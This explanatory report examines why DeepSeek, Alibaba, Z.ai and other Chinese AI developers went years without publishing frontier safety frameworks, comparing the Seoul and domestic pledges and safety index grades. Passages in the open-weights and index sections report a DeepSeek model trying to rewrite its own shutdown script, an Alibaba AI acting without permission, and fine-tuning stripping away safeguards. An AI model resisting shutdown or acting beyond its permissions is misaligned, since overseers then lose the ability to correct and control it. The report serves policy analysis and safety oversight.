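# The absence of published frontier safety frameworks at DeepSeek and other leading Chinese AI developers, 2023 to 2026

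## What a frontier safety framework is and what counts as publishing one

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer says which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if the tests find them. These are large-scale harms such as AI-aided cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Leading US developers began publishing frameworks in 2023. Several of China's most capable developers signed safety pledges in 2024, either in China or at an international summit in Seoul, yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI went years without publishing a framework. DeepSeek released one, a summary of its policy on systemic risk, on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

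### How a framework works

METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025. Nine came from US companies or their subsidiaries, three came from Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, and none came from a Chinese developer.

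A developer first names a risk and describes how a model could contribute to it. The pathways METR found most often were help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each pathway, the developer then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do before the risk becomes severe enough to need new protections.

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR excerpted sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous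 new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models during development too, whether or not it plans to release them.

Setting the threshold in advance matters because a company that sees the test results first can always dismiss them as unimportant. Tests can also underestimate what a determined user could get out of a model, if the model refuses a question it could have answered or fails at a task because it lacked the right tools. Some developers therefore commit to "elicitation", a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a US nonprofit's graded comparison of nine companies, found that the leading companies test variants of their models that do not refuse requests, and give these variants supporting software to work with.

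If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to protect it better against theft, restrict who can use it and how, or stop. Someone also has to decide whether the threshold has been crossed and whether the safeguards are enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of how each harm could come about, although reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that the company's leadership can override the group. The developer also commits to revising the document as models and knowledge of the risks change.

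METR sorted these commitments into nine elements and counted how many of the twelve policies had each.

| Element | What the developer commits to | Policies with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Define the abilities that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protect the model's files from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limit access to dangerous capabilities and prevent their misuse | 12 |
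| Conditions for halting deployment | Stop a release if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop building the model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Test at set points, such as before release | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up internal or external oversight | 12 |
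| Updating | Revise the policy over time | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, oversight and revision, which are easy to promise in general terms. Fewer commit to the elements that could delay a product. Four do not say when they would halt development, and five do not commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a model can be wrongly judged to fall below a threshold.

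### What counts as publishing one

Developers issue several other kinds of document about safety, and commentators often treat them as if they were frameworks.

A signed pledge is a promise, usually in wording that many companies share. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework, so signing does not count as publishing one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is updated over time, lists Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies that had signed but not yet published, along with Mistral AI of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. The Future of Life Institute gave companies a little credit for signing such pledges, which one of its reviewers dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

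A model card describes a single model at the time of its release. According to the technology journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek now promises that its cards and technical reports will disclose, among other things, the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses and known limitations, a description of the training data, and a summary of the safety tests with the reasons for releasing the model. Such a card can be very informative, but it comes after the release decision, and a reader cannot learn from it which test result would have led the company to withhold the model. In DeepSeek's case, the rule for withholding a model comes from the policy under which the company tested it.

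A one-off safety evaluation also concerns one model, and an outside organisation often carries it out. DeepSeek commissioned one from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, which published its assessment of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 25 November 2026. The assessment provides evidence about that model but does not oblige DeepSeek to do anything for its next one.

The hardest case is an unpublished internal policy. It may contain every element on METR's list, and staff may follow it exactly, but nobody outside the company can check the company's conduct against it. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, makes publishing a framework a separate duty from writing and following it. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework.

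For comparing developers, a document counts as a published frontier safety framework if it is public, the developer issued it, and it links the assessment of severe risks to decisions about releasing models. A company can meet this test with a document that lacks several of METR's nine elements, because the test covers only whether a framework exists, not how good it is.

Three borderline documents show what counts as publishing a framework. IBM published a summary of its AI governance practices, but METR did not count it because IBM had not set out how it manages severe AI risks. DeepSeek has a web page that explains the basic principles of its models and how it trains them, to help users understand the technology and avoid misusing it. The page is public and comes from the developer, but it does not count because it makes no commitment about when to release a model. DeepSeek's document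 of 3 December 2026 is also only a summary, and the Beijing News reporter 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, described it as the public digest of an internal framework. It counts because DeepSeek names the risks it assesses and attaches conditions to the release of models according to the results.

### The developers

Eight Chinese companies come up repeatedly in discussions of this subject. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study of Chinese AI as a national security threat for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identifies seven leading developers. Its executive summary includes Baidu where the body has ByteDance, which suggests that the last places on such lists are unsettled.

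Four of the eight are large internet companies that build AI into existing businesses. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. Tencent runs messaging and gaming platforms and a chatbot called Yuanbao. ByteDance, the social media company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao and Seed models. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and a chatbot.

The other four are younger and exist mainly to build AI. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, began as a hedge fund's research project. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, presents it as a pure research laboratory pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and Moonshot AI both grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhipu makes the GLM models and earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises. Moonshot makes the Kimi models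 and was still privately held when Remler wrote in June 2026. MiniMax, like Zhipu, is listed in Hong Kong.

These companies are still releasing models quickly. On 4 December 2026, TechNode published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and also reported a new flagship model from MiniMax, M4, and a new open Qwen model from Alibaba.

### Open weights and guardrails

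How these companies distribute their models affects what a framework can achieve. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Or it can publish them as open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify outside the developer's control. DeepSeek does both, and releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which places very few conditions on users, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

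A developer that hosts a model can add guardrails, which are filters and monitors that check what users ask and what the model produces. The developer can tighten these guardrails or cut off a user at any time. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, explained that the guardrails on a company's servers are not included with the weights, and that the company has less control over later use once it releases the weights.

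When a developer releases a model's weights, the only safeguards that go with them are those trained into the model itself, such as refusing requests for help with weapons. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further on new examples, a process called fine-tuning, and Remler notes that this can remove even strong protections at minimal cost.

In Concordia AI's evaluation, according to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A developer that tested only the hosted version would have seen the lower rate and missed that people who downloaded the weights would be running a model with a rate closer to 40%.

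Releasing a model's weights mainly affects the timing of a framework's commitments. If a developer discovers a dangerous capability in a hosted model after launch, it can add filters or withdraw the service, but it cannot do either for open-weight copies that people already have. Any commitment to halt therefore has to take effect before release, and the tests used to decide whether to halt have to cover the model without its guardrails.

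### What non-publication does not show

Whether a company has published a framework is not a measure of how safe its models are. By July 2026, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published one, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not. The highest grade reviewers gave for a framework was Anthropic's B-minus. xAI received a D with a published framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-minus without one, partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

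The reviewers complained that companies rarely state thresholds in numbers, which leaves outsiders unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Two sets of evaluators also read xAI's commitments differently. In December 2025, METR counted xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment. Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute concluded that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because it had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI may have changed its document in between, but a company can also write down a condition for halting deployment without giving anyone the authority to apply it.

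The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a dangerous level of capability. Reviewers could identify these changes because the earlier versions were public. If the companies had relaxed an internal policy instead, outsiders probably would not have known.

Conversely, a company may test its models thoroughly and publish nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. In September 2025, for example, the *South China Morning Post* cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its systems for frontier risks. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet that relayed the story, added that the scope and timing of the evaluation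 remained unknown and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek had failed.

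## What Chinese developers promised at home and at Seoul

No pledge that DeepSeek is known to have signed obliged it to publish a framework. Chinese developers made their safety promises in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and in a domestic pledge that China's AI industry alliance issued that December. The Seoul commitments oblige signatories to publish a framework, but only two of the eight developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, signed them. Seven of the eight, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the domestic pledge, which has no such requirement.

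### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. The copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the first sixteen companies to sign. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China.

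The commitments are voluntary, but signatories promised to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit in the series, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

They also agreed on much of what a framework should contain. Each signatory would assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models are to them. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has breached it.

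The company then describes what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Signatories kept considerable discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges for itself whether its safeguards are enough. It may leave details out of its public account if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but it should still share them with its government or another trusted body. This exception does not allow a signatory to keep the whole framework private. The definition of frontier AI may be a bigger loophole. The commitments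 apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer some months behind its American rivals could argue that its models did not yet qualify.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company in the first group, although the organisers had approached others before the summit, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Singer added that the other companies' absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

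Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed three days before the summit at which the frameworks were due. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added new organisations on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are on METR's list of companies that had yet to publish a framework, although the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded one for Zhipu in November 2025.

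The four additions brought the total to twenty companies, and METR gave the same total in December 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Moonshot are not among the twenty.

### The domestic commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). These are the domestic commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance issued them, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted them. There are six articles, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives in English:

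1. **Safety teams and risk management.** A company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialist team, and manages risk throughout development and deployment. It sets "safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate safety measures when it releases a model as open source.
2. **Model testing.** Before releasing or updating a model, the company has specialists attack it to find its weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. For large models, the tests concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
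3. **Data security.** The company watches for data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. It encrypts operational data and controls who can see it.
4. **Infrastructure security.** The company monitors the hardware and software it runs AI systems on, tests regularly whether attackers could break in, and prepares a procedure for responding to incidents.
5. **Transparency.** The company discloses its safety governance measures. It tells the public what a model can do, which fields it suits, and what its limitations and risks are, for example in model documentation or a service agreement.
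6. **Frontier research.** The company studies risks in new applications, such as robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. These risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". It shares its findings with the public.

The testing article covers the sectors in which Chinese companies sell AI. A company could follow it without checking whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The research article comes closer to severe risks, and it fits least well with DeepSeek's reported conduct. If DeepSeek did complete an evaluation for frontier risks in 2025 and withheld the results, it did not share those findings with the public, although it could reply that testing its own models is not the kind of research the article covers.

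The signatories are listed under their registered names, so some familiar companies are hard to recognize. DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research, MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu Technology, and ByteDance through its cloud business, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu also signed. The other ten were 01.AI, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, Ant, 360 Security Technology, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

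Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment company ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Moonshot is the only one of the eight developers to have signed neither the domestic pledge nor the Seoul pledge. Many of the 22 domestic signatories do not build frontier models, which may be one reason the articles are so general.

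### Thresholds, halting and publication

The table compares the two texts as they stood in 2024. The first three rows cover the promises a company would need to make before outsiders could expect a framework from it.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Domestic commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risks | The company defines and explains them, and monitors how close its models are | None; the company sets its own "safety risk baselines" |
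| Halting | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| Published framework | Due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None; the company discloses its governance measures |
| Testing before release | Risk assessment, with internal and external red-teaming | Red-teaming by specialists before each release or update |
| Outside scrutiny | The company explains what part outsiders play in assessing its risks and its framework | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" |
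| Responsibility | The company assigns roles and resources | The company names a leader and sets up a team |
| Data and infrastructure | Cybersecurity and protection of unreleased weights | Detailed duties on data, intrusion testing and incident response |
| Open weights | No specific provision | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases |
| Information about models | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses | Capabilities, suitable fields, limitations and risks |

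The domestic text's closest equivalent to a threshold is the "safety risk baseline". In AGORA's English version, companies set "realistic" baselines, but the Chinese wording is closer to baselines that fit a company's actual needs. CAICT kept that wording when it revised the text in 2025, and the cybersecurity site Secrss (2025) reposted it. A developer could set a baseline for how often its chatbot produces prohibited content, keep the figure private and change it at will. The text does not tie the baseline to severe risks or specify what happens when a model fails to meet it.

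The domestic text has no rule for halting either. Companies promise to red-team a model before release, but not that the results will affect the release. If the red team finds that a new model can help an amateur break into a company network, the developer is still committed to some mitigation under the article on risk management, but it decides how much is enough and can release the model on schedule without breaking its promise.

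The transparency article is the strongest evidence that signatories promised to publish something like a framework. They agreed to disclose their "safety and security governance measures", and a company that disclosed all of them, including its procedures for identifying and mitigating risks, might produce a document that resembles a framework. But each company chooses which measures to disclose and in how much detail, and it can put its warnings about risk in a service agreement. A company that published a description of its safety team and ordinary documentation for its models could reasonably claim to have complied with the article.

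A signatory could therefore keep all six promises without publishing a frontier safety framework. The domestic text contains no critical risk thresholds, so Concordia AI understates the difference when it writes that the Seoul commitments place "greater emphasis" on them.

In other respects the domestic commitments are stricter. Companies specifically promise to protect training data and user data, and to test their infrastructure against intruders. They also promise to take measures on open-source releases, though this promise is vague because they decide for themselves which measures are appropriate. Seoul signatories promise to guard unreleased weights against theft, but make no specific promise about weights they release openly, as DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers do.

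Neither text lists the severe risks it refers to. The UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments gave misuse by "bad actors" as an example of what the companies' frameworks would measure. Each Seoul signatory chooses which risks to list but has to publish the list, so outsiders can see what it left out.

### What the companies disclosed in 2025

Soon after the signing, CAICT asked the companies to send details by 15 March 2025 of how they were implementing the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The organisers of the domestic pledge therefore knew about such frameworks. According to Concordia AI, CAICT wanted to use the material to compile best practices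 for the industry.

The disclosures appeared in July 2025, around the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, 18 companies disclosed how they had put the six articles into practice. CAICT and the industry alliance opened a website for the disclosures. Concordia AI looked at the site that summer and found brief summaries of 43 common practices, which it judged "relatively generic" and without detailed insight into individual companies. Readers could learn little from the site about what DeepSeek in particular had done.

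CAICT's report gives a few examples from named companies. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on the risks of its AI infrastructure, services and applications. Tencent and Alibaba set up bodies for AI safety governance. Alibaba also defined compliance points that apply throughout the life of a product, covering personal information, intellectual property, model security and content security, the regulatory aim of keeping prohibited material out of AI output. These measures match the domestic commitments well, but none of them describes a severe risk that would stop a release.

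In the same passage, CAICT recommended that developers define criteria for how much frontier risk they are prepared to accept. Such criteria are close to the threshold that the domestic text lacks. CAICT used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as its example, more than a year after the Chinese companies signed their own pledge.

CAICT also said such criteria are hard to write because developers struggle to turn abstract principles into working requirements, and because companies that apply AI systems cannot easily calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. American developers face the same difficulties. However, the Seoul commitments do not require a company to calculate a probability. It can set thresholds based on a model's capabilities, as most published frameworks do.

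### The revised text and the dispute over DeepSeek's absence

At the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, CAICT released a revised version of the pledge together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. The new version is called the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, but it is a list of promises shared by many companies and does not explain how any one developer will handle its own models.

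The first five articles stayed the same. In the article on research, companies now also promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to look more closely at how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. A new seventh article covers international cooperation, the exchange of best practices and public education about AI. Concordia AI noted that the revision removed the references to agents and robots and did not define the frontier risks it had added. The revision strengthened the pledge on misuse but weakened it on control by removing the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the original's closest reference to loss of human control. It added no thresholds, conditions for halting or duty to publish a framework.

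DeepSeek's position on the revised text was disputed. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article for the magazine AI Frontiers, that key companies including DeepSeek were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader replied beneath the article that this was highly misleading, because the supposed second round was only the industry alliance's plan for future work, so naturally no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments.

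The revised text may never have had a separate signing for DeepSeek to miss. Concordia AI described the five new companies as joining the original group of 17, which includes DeepSeek. When CAICT wrote about both texts in January 2026, it gave its total of 22 signatories for the original one. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched the revised text, but its founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks, so DeepSeek would not have been among them.

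The reader was less accurate about the July document. It consists of seven promises, which the parties adopt as a code of conduct. CAICT's plan to work with the signatories on further disclosures and on testing appeared in its announcement, which Secrss reposted along with the document's text. CAICT's figure of 18 companies fits the reader's account of DeepSeek's own disclosure but does not prove that DeepSeek was one of them.

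DeepSeek's absence from the July launch is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in the pledge. Even if it had endorsed the new text, it would have had no duty to publish a framework.

### Whether the domestic pledge showed convergence

Singer's January 2025 article presented the domestic commitments as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were converging. Companies on both sides promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and build internal safety structures. Some of the wording was so similar that Singer concluded the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

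The Chinese commitments overlap mostly with an introductory list of good practices in the Seoul text. Seoul signatories promise to report a model's capabilities, its limitations and its "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and Chinese signatories promise to describe its capabilities, applicable fields and limitations. Both groups also say they will use AI to help solve society's most serious problems. The thresholds and the promise to halt come later in the Seoul text, in numbered paragraphs. Only the more general of those paragraphs, such as the ones on managing risk throughout a model's life and assigning responsibility for it, have a Chinese counterpart.

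Singer acknowledged this difference, describing the Seoul commitments as "fundamentally focused" on red lines (levels of risk a company treats as unacceptable) and crediting the domestic text for its provisions on data, infrastructure and open source. The two texts can fairly be said to converge on how the companies promised to organise their safety work, but not on the promises that would have produced a published framework.

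Singer also suggested that the domestic pledge might lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. China often launches a domestic project shortly before it joins an international one, Singer argued, so that officials can trace the idea to Chinese roots. It announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the first AI safety summit, in November 2023. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments ten days after Singer's article appeared, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu did not. The AI Frontiers article of October 2025, which Singer co-wrote, found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. Elmgren and colleagues also noted that compliance was patchy worldwide.

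With state support, the domestic commitments could become law. Singer pointed out that Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities, and that the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A law that copied the domestic commitments would require safety teams, red-teaming and data protection, but not a published framework.

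Singer suggested that the Chinese text omitted red lines because the government was trying to revive the economy with AI and did not want to seem to be overregulating after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. This is plausible, but Singer offered no direct evidence from the drafters.

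## What each developer had published by November 2026

Researchers looked for frontier safety frameworks in December 2025 and again in June 2026 and found none from a leading Chinese developer. DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026. The evidence is firmer for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI), because the Future of Life Institute examined them for its July 2026 index. The index did not cover MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, ByteDance or Baidu. The latest comparison for those five is METR's from December 2025, which included no Chinese framework, and the table marks anything later as not checked.

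| Developer | Signed Seoul commitments | Signed domestic commitments | Framework published by 30 November 2026 | Other disclosure on severe risks | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | None found; first published 3 December 2026 | Commissioned outside test of V4 Pro 0813 | 4 December 2026 |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | None found | Some results on misaligned behaviour | 3 June 2026 |
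| Z.ai | Yes, May 2024 | Yes | None, by its own account | Survey answers about testing and emergency plans | 3 June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | Yes | None known in December 2025; not checked since | Not checked | December 2025 |
| Moonshot | No | No | None known in December 2025; not checked since | Not checked | December 2025 |
| Tencent | No | Yes | None known in December 2025; not checked since | Not checked | December 2025 |
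| ByteDance | No | Yes, through its cloud business | None known in December 2025; not checked since | Not checked | December 2025 |
| Baidu | No | Yes | None known in December 2025; not checked since | Not checked | December 2025 |

The table does not show any framework that Alibaba or Z.ai may have published between June and November. The period it doesn't cover is longer for the other five developers.

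At least one Chinese organisation, the state-backed research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, had published a detailed framework by then, which it wrote with Concordia AI. The laboratory is not one of the leading commercial developers, and its framework does not bind them.

### How often developers published test results

The eight developers also published few safety results for individual models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that these companies and a ninth, StepFun, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. For the other 13, the company had disclosed something about safety, but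 SemiAnalysis could not match a result to the model.

The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than a count of their main models would. The nine companies released 857 models, about 95 each, so the total must include many minor versions and small models that nobody would expect to help with a biological weapon. But the figure also seems to count safety results of every kind, from tests of how often a chatbot gives offensive answers to tests of whether it can break into a network. The share of releases with published results on severe risks cannot be higher than 3.6% and is probably lower.

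Only nine of the 857 models had a published result at or before launch, and the other 22 of the 31 results came out afterwards. A late result can still help people decide whether to use a model, but outsiders can't use it before the weights are public. China Economic Review notes that the companies could have run tests privately.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute studied far fewer companies than SemiAnalysis but in much more depth. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

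Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. Each reviewer graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade.

Reviewers accustomed to American disclosure practices might give Chinese companies lower scores for following different ones. The institute tried to limit this by including a summary of Chinese regulation in the evidence for each domain. The panel also included Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

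The table gives the grades of the four companies without a published framework, next to those of Anthropic, which did best overall.

| Domain | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F |
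| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F | F |

DeepSeek's overall grade had fallen from a D in the previous edition, and Z.ai's had fallen from a D to a D-minus. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies for the index in April 2026, but the institute made an exception and kept it for one more edition because it was continuing research towards more powerful systems.

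Mistral, a French company, had signed the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but reviewers still graded it below all three Chinese companies overall. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem rather than a regional one.

The framework grades are a weaker guide to the differences between the Chinese companies than they appear. In the evidence sheets for this domain, the institute put DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in a single column, noted that none had a public framework, and filled the column with passages from the domestic commitments, so reviewers had the same text for all three. It marked the column "not applicable" where a framework would explain how a company looks for unknown risks or makes its risk tolerance measurable. The credit that Z.ai and Alibaba received for having dedicated safety teams probably explains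 why they got a D-minus and DeepSeek an F.

The column also mixes two versions of the domestic commitments. The institute wrote that the three companies had signed the 2024 text, but its heading refers to the July 2025 revision, and it quotes the revised article on research, which the companies may never have signed. If this affected the grades at all, it probably helped the companies, because the revision has stronger wording on misuse.

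For its evidence sheets on risk assessment, the institute looked for tests of whether each company's main model could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. It recorded that Z.ai had released the same version of GLM-5 that it used for its final round of safety evaluations, but found no details of what those evaluations covered.

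Z.ai published one relevant number, a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym. This public benchmark measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute did not count the score as risk assessment, although Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7. A developer can therefore use a CyberGym score to advertise a model's skill or to assess its danger. In a frontier safety framework, a company would specify how high the score may go before it has to act.

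Reviewers found Alibaba more transparent than its peers about "misalignment propensity", a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its users or developer. They also credited the company with properly handling an incident in which its AI acted without permission. These disclosures concern severe risks only in a loose sense, since misaligned behaviour is one route to loss of human control, and they include no rule about when Alibaba would hold a model back.

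### Z.ai and the other Seoul signatories

Z.ai's lack of a framework is the hardest to attribute to general secrecy. Reviewers judged the company more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Asked about the framework it had promised at Seoul, it chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The deadline had passed about fifteen months earlier.

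In its other answers, Z.ai said it has a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). It said it had tested its ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, and had held a live emergency drill in the past year. It also reported having a written emergency plan, a named incident commander and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies.

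Two of Z.ai's answers come closer to what a framework would contain. Z.ai said that a written policy requires it to notify a regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it does not intend to release the model. If so, Z.ai has a threshold that it has not made public. The company also said that it had tested its current model by training it to excel at potentially dangerous tasks involving deception and autonomy, but its answers do not include any results. Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had not done this for their current models, although OpenAI had done it for an earlier open-weight model.

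The institute could not verify what companies told it, and Z.ai had an incentive to present itself well. Still, the answers suggest that Z.ai already had some of the material for a framework. The company said it had not published its plan for controlling very advanced AI because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. American companies that did publish faced the same conditions. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had also signed a public statement of October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at the other eight companies in the index had signed it.

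In November 2025, however, a Future of Life Institute sheet listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The entry closely matches one of the preset answers in the institute's survey, so it may only reflect an option that someone at Z.ai selected. METR counted no Chinese framework the following month, and Z.ai said in 2026 that it had none. Z.ai may have published a document and withdrawn it, but the 2025 entry is more likely a mistake.

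MiniMax and 01.AI, the other two Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, also had no policy in METR's December 2025 comparison of published policies. All twelve policies in the comparison came from the twenty Seoul signatories.

| Home of the signatory | Signed | Published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| Other countries except China | 6 | 3 |
| China | 3 | 0 |

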